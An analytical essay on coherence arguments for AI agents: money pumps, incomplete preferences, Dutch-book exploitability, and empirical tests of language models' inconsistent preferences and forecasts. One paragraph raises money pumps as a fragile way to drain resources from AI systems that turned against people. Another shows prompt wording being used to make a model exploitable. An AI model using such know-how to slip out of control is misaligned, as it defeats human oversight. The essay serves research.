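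An agent might also have learned to write less whenever a prompt mentions a high price. To rule this out, the experimenter could double both the price and the reward for a right answer. An agent that maximises its expected score should then stop reasoning at the same point as before. The experimenter could also include the table of accuracies in half of the prompts. If the agent adjusted its stopping point to the price only in that half, this would suggest that it can weigh costs but cannot predict what further reasoning would achieve.

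## Whether preferences should be coherent when coherence takes work

An agent that thinks only briefly about each choice will sometimes choose inconsistently. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, capable agents will get rid of these inconsistencies. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) credits Steve Omohundro with the first version of the argument and Eliezer Yudkowsky with developing it.

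According to the argument, an agent that violates an axiom of expected utility theory will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI systems competent, and a competent system doesn't accept sure losses, so advanced systems will satisfy the axioms. A *representation theorem* shows that any agent that satisfies the axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility, even if it never calculates expected utilities.

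### Money pumps and foresight

The academic who paid the dean $60 to end up with the original contract did not look ahead. Someone who knew all the offers in advance would take the assistant professorship and refuse the next swap, because it leads back to the full professorship at a further cost. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore describes a different series of offers that works on agents who look ahead.

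Suppose the dean first offers to let the academic keep the full professorship for $20 and hear no more offers. If the academic refuses, the dean offers the associate post, and if the academic refuses again, the assistant post. An academic who refuses every offer keeps the full professorship without paying.

The academic still prefers a full professorship to an associate post, an associate post to an assistant post, and an assistant post to a full professorship, and so would accept the last offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and the academic would take the associate post. That makes the first offer a choice between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20, so the academic pays the $20 for the full professorship. Gustafsson shows that a longer version can extract more than $1,000,000 if small extra payments don't change the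 preferences.

An academic who considered each offer without looking ahead would avoid the pump. Nobody pays $20 to keep what they already have, so this academic would refuse the first two offers and accept the assistant post at the end. A pump that works on an agent with foresight may therefore fail on one without it, and vice versa.

Gustafsson assumes that an agent chooses only by comparing the options it still has. An academic who planned to refuse all three offers and stuck to the plan would lose nothing. But when the last offer came, sticking to the plan would mean turning down a post the academic prefers.

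### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose objection Bales discusses, denies that arguments of this kind establish completeness for AI agents. Only the money pumps, not the representation theorem, connect the axioms to losing money, and they rely on assumptions about how the agent chooses.

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. Thornley points out that an agent may do neither. Suppose someone is torn between a job as a lawyer and one as a musician. If they were indifferent, they would choose law if it paid an extra $100 a year. Often they would still be torn, which means they have a *preferential gap* between the two jobs.

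A gap seems to allow a money pump. The person could swap the lawyer's job for the musician's, then swap that for a lawyer's job paying $100 less. Neither swap goes against a preference, but together they cost the person $100 a year. Thornley proposes that the person never take an option worse than one they have already turned down. They would then refuse the second swap, which doesn't go against a preference either, because they don't prefer the worse-paid lawyer's job to the musician's. The academic with cyclic preferences can't avoid a money pump as easily.

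This rule conflicts with Gustafsson's assumption because it makes a choice depend on options that are no longer available. That may be a good objection to the rule if the question is what rationality requires. It is a weaker reason to predict that AI agents won't follow the rule, because a developer could build one that does. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how an AI system behaves, though he doesn't defend this in detail. An observer who saw only that the agent made the first swap and refused the second would see nothing that conflicts with complete preferences.

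Thornley's rule also requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. In a simple series of swaps, an agent can avoid this by keeping what it has unless it strictly prefers the new option. If its strict preferences are transitive, it can't end up with something worse than it started with, because every swap is an improvement. This policy is a form of status quo bias, and here it protects the agent without requiring it to compare every pair of options. Thornley also notes that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms rely on completeness, so they may not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

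### Paying to avoid a tiny risk

Bales's own objection concerns continuity, which rules out treating any outcome as infinitely bad. Suppose a system running a delivery fleet prefers a finished delivery to a cancelled one, and a cancelled one to a fatal crash, but cancels the delivery if there is any chance of a crash. It would also pay a penny to remove that chance, whether it was one in a hundred or one in a billion.

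With a million deliveries a day, the system could spend $10,000 a day on negligible risks. This looks foolish, but it is not a money pump, because each penny buys a real reduction in risk. Gustafsson doesn't claim to have a full money pump for continuity either. One could argue that advanced AI will avoid such spending as well, but Bales doubts that it necessarily will.

Even with a complete argument for coherence, we could predict little about what an agent will do unless we also knew what it wants. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) makes the similar point about training that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

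### The work of checking

All of this leaves out the effort of finding inconsistencies. Andrews proposes measuring the inconsistency of a set of probabilities by the largest sure profit that someone could make from betting against them:

*L*(*p*) = max over *b* of min over ω of Σ *b*ᵢ(1ᵢ(ω) − *p*ᵢ), with Σ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here *p*ᵢ is the agent's probability for statement *i*, *b*ᵢ is the bettor's stake on it, and 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if the statement is true in state ω and 0 otherwise. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, *L*(*p*) is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent. If an agent gives rain a probability of 50 percent and no rain 40 percent, a bettor can buy two tickets, one paying $1 if it rains and the other paying $1 if it doesn't, for a total of 90 cents. The bettor is certain to collect $1, a profit of 10 cents, or 5 cents per ticket, so *L*(*p*) is 0.05.

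A computer can calculate *L*(*p*) in time that grows as a fixed power of the number of statements and states. But the number of states can be huge, since thirty separate yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways.

Clever methods can avoid listing all the states in some cases, but probably not in all. The problem of deciding whether any probability distribution fits a given list of probabilities for statements built from basic facts with "and", "or" and "not" is *NP-complete*. This means that a fast method for every case of this problem would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December 2026.

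Researchers used to infer that the hardest cases of such problems take exponential time. They relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said the same of a basic logic problem called 3-SAT. Lance Fortnow's "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis that month with a machine-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The inference therefore no longer works. But a method can be faster than exponential and still be useless in practice. One that took 2^√*n* steps would need about 10³⁰ steps for a problem of size 10,000.

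An agent can easily be coherent if it doesn't have to be accurate. If the basic facts can combine in any way, it can pick one combination and be certain of it. All its probabilities are then 0 or 1, and they are coherent. Making sensible estimates coherent while keeping them sensible takes work.

Preferences are easier to check for coherence. A program can quickly find any cycles in a full list of choices between pairs, so most of the effort goes into making the comparisons. 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and comparing them all costs about $624 at half a cent of computation each. A standard sorting method can rank the outcomes with about 4,000 comparisons, or $20, and the ranking contains no cycles. But the agent then has to follow the ranking instead of judging each pair afresh, even when the fresh judgment would be better.

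### When a repair costs more than it saves

Suppose the agent with the inconsistent rain forecasts could correct them with $8 of computation. If it sells only 100 tickets, it can lose at most $5 through the inconsistency, so it should not correct them. If it sells 1,000, it could lose $50, and correcting them is worthwhile if the chance of meeting a bettor who fully exploits the inconsistency is above 16 percent.

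The agent may also be able to wait until something goes wrong before repairing its preferences. Suppose a preference cycle would cost it $60 before it noticed, and a repair costs $10 whether made now or later. If the chance that anyone ever exploits the cycle is *q*, waiting costs $70 × *q* on average, counting both the loss and the repair. Waiting is therefore better if *q* is below one in seven. If the first loss could be $1,000,000, as in Gustafsson's longer pump, waiting is better only if *q* is below about one in 100,000.

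These calculations give a stronger case for repair in AI models than in people, because a developer can correct a model once and then run many copies. If a million copies each have a one in 100,000 chance of losing $60, the expected loss is $600, so a $10 repair is worthwhile. For a single copy, the expected loss would be less than a tenth of a cent.

So a competent agent need not be fully coherent. If its computation is limited, it should fix inconsistencies that are easy to find or likely to cause large losses, and it may rationally leave the rest. This doesn't show that developers or training actually remove inconsistencies on this basis.

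### How consistent language models' preferences are

*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs from a set of 500 possible states of the world. Larger models chose more decisively and had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples of states formed a cycle, compared with the 25 percent we'd expect from random choices. But 500 states form about 20.7 million triples, so a 1 percent rate would mean about 200,000 cycles.

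Models don't always make the same choice when asked the same question again. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that this isn't irrational in itself, but it means researchers have to decide how often a model must pick an option before they call it a preference. Gemini sometimes answered "Both" or "Neither". The paper treats this as indifference, but it could also indicate a preferential gap.

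*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found patterns in language models' choices that random noise around a single ranking doesn't explain, although many researchers treat the variation as such noise. If noise were the only source of variation, a model that picked *x* over *y* 80 percent of the time and *y* over *z* 70 percent of the time would have to pick *x* over *z* at least 80 percent of the time. The paper tested this condition and found structured violations, for example in GPT-OSS-20B's choices in moral dilemmas.

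The paper finds that several rankings predict the choices better than one does. Suppose a model uses the rankings *xyz*, *yzx* and *zxy* equally often. Each ranking is coherent, but the model will prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, each two thirds of the time. The model would have to settle on one ranking to remove this cycle, and more precise calculation wouldn't determine which.

A model can also rank a fixed list well and fail when the options change slightly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took statements from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should never pick a more desirable version less often than a less desirable one.

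On average, only 59.5 percent of the models' seven-point curves met this condition, yet the models ordered the versions correctly 97 percent of the time when comparing them directly. The test is strict, since a curve fails if one point dips slightly. Most curves rose overall, so the models' preferences are far from random. Larger models were not reliably more coherent. GPT-5.4-Mini, for example, did better than the full GPT-5.4.

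In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described a person's tastes to six models and asked how much that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. Suppose a model says the person would pay up to $500 for a flight that costs $400, and up to $450 for one that costs $300. The second is the better deal by $50, so raising its price by exactly $50 should make the two equally attractive.

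In 42 to 88 percent of comparisons, depending on the model, the two kinds of answer disagreed by more than chance would explain. In 2 to 12.5 percent, they clearly favoured opposite offers. Even the single set of values that best fitted a model's answers was off by 2 to 6 percent of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 percent for hotels. These were judgments about someone else, so they may be weak evidence of what the models themselves prefer. But an assistant that shops for a user could buy the wrong item because of how its software phrases the question, even if no one is trying to exploit it.

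Narrower tests have given better results. Andrews describes a 2023 study in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods. Its choices were almost perfectly consistent with maximising some utility function, and more consistent than people's. But the study used only two goods and relatively few budgets, so there was less opportunity for inconsistency.

### Whether models act on what they report

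Money-pump arguments assume that an agent acts on its preferences. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They worked out each model's ranking of outcomes from its choices, and the ranking predicted 94 percent of further choices. Then they told each model to write something for a competition, such as an essay or a grant abstract, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other models judged the entries without knowing about the outcome.

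When the models wrote entries for an outcome they ranked highly, those entries beat the ones they wrote for a low-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could do better work, since the entries they wrote after being explicitly urged to make an effort won 76.8 percent of the time.

This may be because even the low-ranked outcomes were often good. In three of the four categories, every outcome was a number of lives saved, and the models ranked the outcomes by the nationality, religion or species of those saved. When winning would fund something harmful, the models wrote worse entries than they did with no outcome attached. So outcomes can affect how well models work, even though the finer differences in how the models ranked them apparently had no effect.

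A model's choices can also be inconsistent with its stated beliefs. Andrews describes a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues that asked models for probabilities in decision tasks and found that these didn't fully explain their choices. Suppose a model gives two patients the same probability of infection but recommends treating only the one with a cough. If the cough matters only as evidence of infection, the stated probability should already account for it, so the model isn't choosing by the probability it reports. Making that model's stated probabilities coherent might not change its decisions at all.

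### Whether more reasoning buys coherence

If inconsistencies remain because removing them takes computation, models that compute more should be more coherent. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without written reasoning on all four axioms. They tested completeness by asking each question twice with the options in a different order, and transitivity by looking for preference cycles among three options. For continuity, they offered a choice between $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, then raised the chance of $30 in small steps to see whether the model switched only once. For independence, they checked whether mixing the same third prospect into both options changed the choice.

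The models that reasoned followed the axioms more consistently. But in the continuity and independence tests, the prompt included an instruction to maximise money. Given that goal, the gamble is better than $20 whenever the chance of $30 is above 50 percent, so these tests mostly show that reasoning helps with arithmetic. The completeness test counted "incomparable" as a violation, which Thornley would dispute. The transitivity test is better evidence, since its prompts did not necessarily supply a goal.

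A model's written reasoning doesn't always determine its choice. In one example, a Qwen model wrote at length about whether it preferred $20 or $30, concluded that it should say it was indifferent, and then chose $30.

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both ways. The table shows the percentage of curves that never fell as the statement became more desirable:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
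|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Five of the six models improved with reasoning, and the smallest GPT model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. Some of the gain may be an artefact of the scoring, because a flat curve counts as a success. A model that always rejects a statement, however desirable it becomes, gets a perfect score. With reasoning, all six models had fewer curves with a clear upward trend, so they may have become more decisive as well as more coherent.

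In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use "incoherent" in a different sense when they report what seems to be the opposite result, that models' mistakes were more incoherent the longer the models reasoned. They gave models the same question many times and divided the error into bias, which stays the same, and variance, which changes between attempts. They measured incoherence as variance divided by total error.

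A model that always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no variance, so its cycle wouldn't show up in a measure based on the share of error that comes from variance. That share can also rise while a model improves. If the error from bias falls from 8 to 2 and the error from variance falls from 2 to 1, the share from variance rises from 20 to 33 percent.

Hägele and colleagues compared hard questions with easy ones, and also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. In the longer attempts, a higher share of the error came from variance, at about the same accuracy. This doesn't show that reasoning causes the variance, because a model may write more on attempts that have already gone wrong. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, the share of error from variance fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This test is closer to what Tak and colleagues tested,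 and the two results are compatible.

Andrews reports that Paleka and colleagues found substantial inconsistencies between logically related probability forecasts, even in models that reason at length. None of these studies measured how much consistency across different questions improves with each additional thousand tokens, so we can't yet say how much computation a given amount of coherence takes.

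Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts reduces variance in proportion to their number. If bias contributes 0.06 to the error and variance 0.04, averaging four attempts reduces the total from 0.10 to 0.07, while averaging sixteen takes four times the computation and reduces it only to 0.0625. Combining answers can also make a model's preferences less coherent if the model switches between several rankings. Suppose it uses the rankings *xyz*, *yzx* and *zxy* equally often. Answering each of the three comparisons once produces a cycle a third of the time. Taking the majority of fifteen answers to each comparison produces a cycle about 76 percent of the time.

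## When a resource-limited agent can be exploited

An incoherent agent loses money to an opponent only if the opponent finds the inconsistency, works out the right bets and gets the agent to accept them. This takes computation, which is limited for the opponent too. If every possible opponent would have to spend more to find a flaw than it could win, the agent can safely leave the flaw unfixed. The pseudorandom tennis serves described earlier are safe for the same reason.

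### Profit per unit staked

An agent's *exploitability* is the guaranteed profit per unit staked that a given class of opponents can take from it. For opponents who can place any bets, this is Andrews's measure *L*(*p*) from the previous section. Profit is measured per unit staked because, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out, a bettor with a Dutch book can make the total profit as large as they like by multiplying every stake by the same number. Below, a ticket that pays $1 counts as one unit staked, whatever its price.

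Suppose an agent gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and its negation a probability of 0.5. As with the inconsistent rain forecasts, an opponent can make 5 cents per ticket, this time by selling the agent both tickets for $1.10 and paying out $1, so the agent's exploitability is 0.05.

The same number measures how far the agent is from being coherent. The nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45, and each of the agent's probabilities is 0.05 away from it. In general,

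*L*(*p*) = min over coherent *q* of max over *i* of |*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ|,

where *p*ᵢ is again the agent's probability for statement *i*, and *q* can be any coherent set of probabilities for the same statements.

One half of the proof is easy. Suppose some coherent *q* differs from the agent's probabilities by at most *d* on every statement. If *q* gave the true probabilities, every ticket would be mispriced by at most *d*, so no bettor could make more than *d* per unit on average, and therefore none can guarantee more than *d*. For the other half, a bettor who knows the true probabilities can put everything on the worst-priced ticket and earn, on average, the gap between its price and its true probability. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, implies that a bettor who doesn't know the true probabilities can guarantee as much as the informed bettor would earn on average if those probabilities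 were the least favourable ones. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) both give this proof of a result that was already known.

An incoherent agent loses a little accuracy even without an opponent. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes a theorem by Predd and colleagues that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better whatever happens. Suppose the score is the sum of squared errors, so lower is better. The agent's probabilities of 0.6 for the claim and 0.5 for its negation score 0.41 if the claim is true and 0.61 if it is false. The coherent probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 score 0.405 and 0.605, slightly lower in both cases.

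Being wrong usually costs an agent much more than being open to a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar mention a forecaster who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150 percent. No one can make a Dutch book against this forecaster, but almost anyone who bets against the forecast will win.

An agent can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose a model currently forecasts a 50 percent chance of rain on Saturday. It gives Friday's pressure reading equal chances of being low or high, and its forecast would be 90 percent after a low reading and 30 percent after a high one. Its expected forecast after the reading is therefore 60 percent, which differs from its current forecast by 0.1. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* that a gap of *D* lets a bettor take up to *D*/(1 + *D*) of the model's initial wealth for certain, or about 9 percent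 here. In their experiments, incoherence often changed which data a model chose to collect, but the resulting harm depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were.

An agent that hasn't found its inconsistencies can still protect itself by buying tickets for less than it sells them for. If the agent in the first example buys at 0.05 below its stated probabilities, the opponent gets only $1.00 for the two tickets and makes no profit. A margin equal to the agent's exploitability is always enough, because the nearest coherent probabilities then lie between its buying and selling prices. But a wide margin also makes the agent miss good trades.

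### Opponents who can combine more claims

Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are yes-or-no questions, and an agent is certain that *A* and *B* have different answers, that *B* and *C* do, and that *A* and *C* do. At least two of the three questions must have the same answer, so at most two of the agent's three beliefs can be true.

An opponent who checks these beliefs two at a time finds no inconsistency, because any two of them can be true together. By checking all three, the opponent can sell the agent one ticket on each belief, for $3 in total, and pay out at most $2. This guarantees a profit of at least $1, or one third of the amount staked. The nearest coherent probabilities are two thirds for each belief, which also differ from the agent's by one third.

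Dragonevskiy classifies opponents by how many claims they can combine in one set of bets. If that number is capped, the time a program needs to check every combination grows as a power of the total number of claims, and a higher cap means a higher power. A thousand claims form about 500,000 pairs, 166 million groups of three and 41 billion groups of four. Without a cap, the opponent faces the NP-complete problem described in the previous section. Logical induction instead limits how long its traders' programs can run.

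Flaws that involve more beliefs also pay an exploiter less per dollar staked. If an agent has *k* beliefs and every smaller group of them is coherent, bets on all *k* can guarantee a profit of at most 1/*k* of the total stake. This is because, for each belief, some coherent set of probabilities matches the agent's on all the others. The average of these *k* sets is also coherent. Each belief's probability matches the agent's in all but one set, so its average is off by at most 1/*k*. If a flaw appears only when 101 beliefs are combined, bets can therefore guarantee at most about 1 cent per $1 staked.

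### When the search pays

A search is worthwhile for the opponent if

*f* × *L* × *S* > *c*,

where *f* is the chance of finding a flaw, *L* is the profit per unit staked, *S* is the total stake the agent will accept before someone notices the losses, and *c* is the cost of searching and placing the bets.

Suppose an opponent is sure that an agent has a flaw like the one with *A*, *B* and *C* somewhere among its thousand beliefs, and checking each group of three costs a thousandth of a cent. Checking them all costs about $1,660, so the search is profitable only if the agent will accept stakes of about $5,000 or more. An operator who stops the agent after $1,000 of bets makes the search unprofitable. But if the same bets work against ten copies of the agent, the opponent can make about $3,300, which more than covers the search. Language models are more exposed to this than people are, because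 many copies of a model share the same flaws.

An opponent who knows where a model tends to be inconsistent can find a way to exploit it with much less searching. Andrews cites Chadwick and colleagues, who constructed Dutch books and money pumps against language models in 2025.

### How exploitable language models' forecasts are

Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen language models on forecasts of stock returns, using 100 combinations of a stock and a date between August and December 2025. Each model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns. Andrews and Sarkar divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, which can form 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. Each model gave its probability for each event in a separate session, so it couldn't see its other answers. A program then computed the best Dutch book against the 14 answers. Including the further tests described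 below, the study used 365,100 questions.

In one case, a model gave a probability of 40 percent to a small fall, 38.33 percent to a small rise and 81.67 percent to one or the other. The first two add up to only 78.33 percent. If tickets that pay $1 are priced at these probabilities, a bettor who buys one on the fall and one on the rise, and sells one on the combined event, is certain to make 3.34 cents, or about 1.1 cents per ticket.

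An opponent's average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per $1 staked against GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate. An opponent who spent $20 finding and placing the bets would need to stake about $9,700 in total to break even against GPT-OSS-120B, but only about $100 against Mistral. These profits are hypothetical because the models weren't offering to trade.

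The profit from GPT-OSS-120B, the model Andrews and Sarkar used for their further tests, depended heavily on how they asked the questions. It almost disappeared when they asked for all 14 probabilities in one session. It rose when they added questions linking two stocks or gave the model a relevant news headline. Averaging five answers to each question reduced the profit only slightly, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95 percent of the questions.

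Irrelevant notes from the person asking could raise the profit about tenfold. Two notes had the largest effect. In one, the person said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70 percent. In the other, they said they felt optimistic. An opponent who can write part of the prompt may therefore be able to create an inconsistency instead of searching for one.

### Coherent parts, incoherent whole

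An agent made of several models can be incoherent even if each model is coherent. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes an agent that asked four models which sector would have the largest US stock-market launch of an AI startup in 2026. Each model saw only one of the four possible sectors, and their probabilities added up to 2.50. Someone who sold the agent a ticket on each sector would collect $2.50 and pay out $1, for a profit of $1.50, or 37.5 cents per ticket.

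In the main experiment, Kotawala randomly divided related questions among four models. When exactly one of several outcomes had to happen, the combined probabilities were incoherent 94 percent of the time. With more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the rate was 97.8 percent, although the average distance from coherence fell by 39 percent.

Kotawala also measured how much the agent's incoherence would cost someone who relied on it. For a bettor who divided money among the outcomes in proportion to the agent's probabilities, making those probabilities coherent first raised the average log payoff by 0.115, or about 12 percent per bet. For bettors whose own methods already corrected the probabilities, the gain was only 0.006. So incoherence can cost a bettor money even when no opponent exploits it, but a simple correction can remove most of that cost.

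A program that was given the relations between the questions made the correction in about a millisecond. So the difficult part is often identifying which answers to compare, and the four models were not told that their questions were related.

### Training against an opponent

Dragonevskiy tested whether training could make models harder to exploit, and began by measuring four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Within a single question format, the median profit from betting against each model was below 0.05, the level at which Dragonevskiy had planned to end the project. But the models often gave different probabilities for the same claim when one question asked for yes or no in Russian and the other asked for true or false in English. Betting on these differences earned an average of 0.15 per unit staked against the smallest Qwen model and 0.06 against the largest. The largest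 was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but the median profit was between 0.43 and 0.48 on questions about which mountain was higher or which river was longer.

Dragonevskiy then trained the smallest model to answer factual questions, with a penalty equal to the most an opponent could profit by combining two prices. The median profit from betting on a claim and its negation fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 after training on the questions alone. But two of the four training runs went wrong, with the model giving either a probability of 0.5 to everything or extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts. Both kinds of answer are coherent, so the penalty did not discourage them. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan describe a similar problem in logical reasoning, where a model can appear consistent by never committing to a claim or its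 negation.

Adding a second penalty, for inaccurate probabilities, solved most of this. These are the averages over ten runs of each kind:

| Training | Profit on negations (median) | Profit between formats (mean) | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% |
| Questions and both penalties | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% |

The accuracy penalty alone did not reduce the profit between formats, so the exploitability penalty caused that improvement. On negations, the accuracy penalty alone lowered the median profit to 0.118.

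Dragonevskiy had predicted that training against opponents who combine two prices would not protect a model from opponents who combine three. The results were mixed. Chains of comparisons, such as "*X* is older than *Y*, and *Y* is older than *Z*", became more coherent even though the opponent had never bet on them. But claims joined by "and" did not clearly improve in the first experiment.

In another experiment, the opponent was a small neural network that had to learn which bets to make. It chose among eight sets of bets, four that might guarantee a profit and four decoys that never could, without being told which were which. The share of its budget that it put on the four genuine sets rose from about half to 75 percent. This suggests that an opponent may not need much computation to find simple flaws, although the experimenter had already narrowed the search to these eight sets.

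The method was less reliable on the seven-billion-parameter model. With the same settings, one of four runs collapsed and got only 51 percent of the facts right. None of the four exploratory runs with other settings collapsed. Dragonevskiy also found that this model was almost completely confident in most of its answers before this training. Part of its apparent coherence therefore came from overconfidence, which an opponent with better information could exploit without a Dutch book.

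In *Rethinking LLM Confidence* (presented at ICML 2026), Matta, Naphade and Zou train models with a direct penalty for four kinds of Dutch book. They report that this improves coherence more than training the models to give accurate confidence estimates, both on questions like those in training and on different ones. Before this training, the models were less confident about the logically easier of two questions 31 percent of the time.

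### Three causes of incoherence

A model may be incoherent because it hasn't done enough computation to notice that its answers conflict, as with the three beliefs about *A*, *B* and *C*. In that case, longer reasoning should help. Two other explanations of the incoherence suggest that longer reasoning won't help.

A language model's training objective can make it exploitable. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from an author who denies it. The author who asserts it writes formally 60 percent of the time, and the one who denies it 40 percent of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.6 after a formal question and 0.4 after an informal one. An opponent can use formal language to sell the model a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true, then use informal language to buy an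 identical ticket from it for 40 cents. The payouts cancel, so the opponent keeps 20 cents whether or not the claim is true.

Dragonevskiy proves this for any difference in style. More data or a larger model doesn't help, because the model is already predicting the text as well as possible. Dragonevskiy accepts that using style as evidence about the author is rational for predicting the text, but points out that a user's phrasing is no evidence about whether the claim is true. The theorem shows that training on text can produce inconsistencies between formats, but Dragonevskiy acknowledges that it doesn't show that the inconsistencies in the experiments arose this way.

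The other explanation concerns how a model turns probabilities for words into an answer. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, imagines a model that is unsure what to say about two events, *A* and *B*, that can't both happen. It gives these weights to three sets of answers, each of which is coherent:

| Weight | Probability of *A* | Probability of *B* | Probability of *A* or *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
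| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the model always picks the most likely answer, it will give 30 percent for *A* and 40 percent for *B*, but also 30 percent for "*A* or *B*", because that answer has a total weight of 0.6. With tickets that pay $100, it will buy one on *A* for $30 and one on *B* for $40, and sell one on "*A* or *B*" for $30. It is then certain to lose $40, or about 13 cents per $1 staked. A person with the same uncertainty could be coherent by using the weighted averages, which are 21, 25 and 46 percent. Picking an answer at random according to the weights makes the model even less consistent. Goldstein shows that choosing between actions in the same way can produce preference cycles.

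Goldstein thinks that larger models will have the same problem, because a good predictor of text remains uncertain about the next word. He accepts that the problem arises mainly when each question starts a new session. Within one conversation, the model's earlier answers of 30 and 40 percent are part of its input, so it can answer 70. He therefore distinguishes the underlying model, which may be incoherent, from an agent that exists only within one conversation and may be coherent.

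A model could also avoid exploitation by being almost certain of the next word whenever it states a probability or makes a choice. Goldstein argues that training discourages such certainty. That argument is less convincing for models that reason in writing first, because once a model has written out a calculation that gives 21 percent, it can be nearly certain that the next number should be 21.

Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources away from AI systems that turned against them. This safeguard would be fragile. A system that could see its earlier choices might avoid the trades, and opponents could use the same weakness against systems working for people.

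### Telling the causes apart

Random variation can't be the main reason for GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistent forecasts, since the model nearly always repeated its answers. Kotawala also found that incoherence remained when the models picked the most likely word every time. But neither result rules out Goldstein's explanation, because his example works without randomness.

GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it gave all 14 forecasts together. This fits his point about continuous conversations. It also fits the first explanation, because conflicts are easier to find when the model sees the questions together.

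The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. Tak and colleagues found that it improved compliance with the axioms, while Matta and colleagues report that it made confidence estimates more useful but not coherent. In one of Kotawala's tests, a reasoning model that coordinated the others produced no incoherent forecasts in 200 attempts. But it both used about 6.7 calls per outcome and could coordinate all the answers, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the extra computation.

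A better test would be to ask the same model the same questions in separate sessions, with reasoning budgets of, say, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, and compute the most profitable Dutch book each time. If limited computation is the cause, the profit from bets on related claims in one format should fall as the budget rises. It should fall first for inconsistencies between two claims and later for those that involve three or four.

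If the training objective makes the agent exploitable, a bettor who asks it about one claim in two formats and bets on the difference between its answers should make about the same profit at every reasoning budget. This part of the experiment should use disputed claims, because an agent that could settle a claim by calculation would give the same answer in both formats. Training the agent to avoid losing such bets should reduce the profit even if the reasoning budget stays the same.

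An experimenter could test Goldstein's explanation by replacing the model's most likely answer with the average of all its possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. In his example, this would make the forecasts coherent without any further reasoning. The experimenter would have to track accuracy throughout, because a model that started answering 0.5 to every question would look like a success.

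### Stronger agents against weaker ones

Stronger agents can also profit from weaker ones by bargaining better. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a market in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the market ran for a week in December 2025 with 69 participants, each with a budget of $100.

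ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* explains that Anthropic ran four versions of the market and, in two of them, randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.5, its most advanced model at the time, or the less powerful Claude Haiku 4.5. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that, on average, Opus sellers earned $2.68 more per item and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. Each of these differences is more than a tenth of the average deal in the real market, which was about $22. Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. Participants with the weaker model did not clearly notice their disadvantage.

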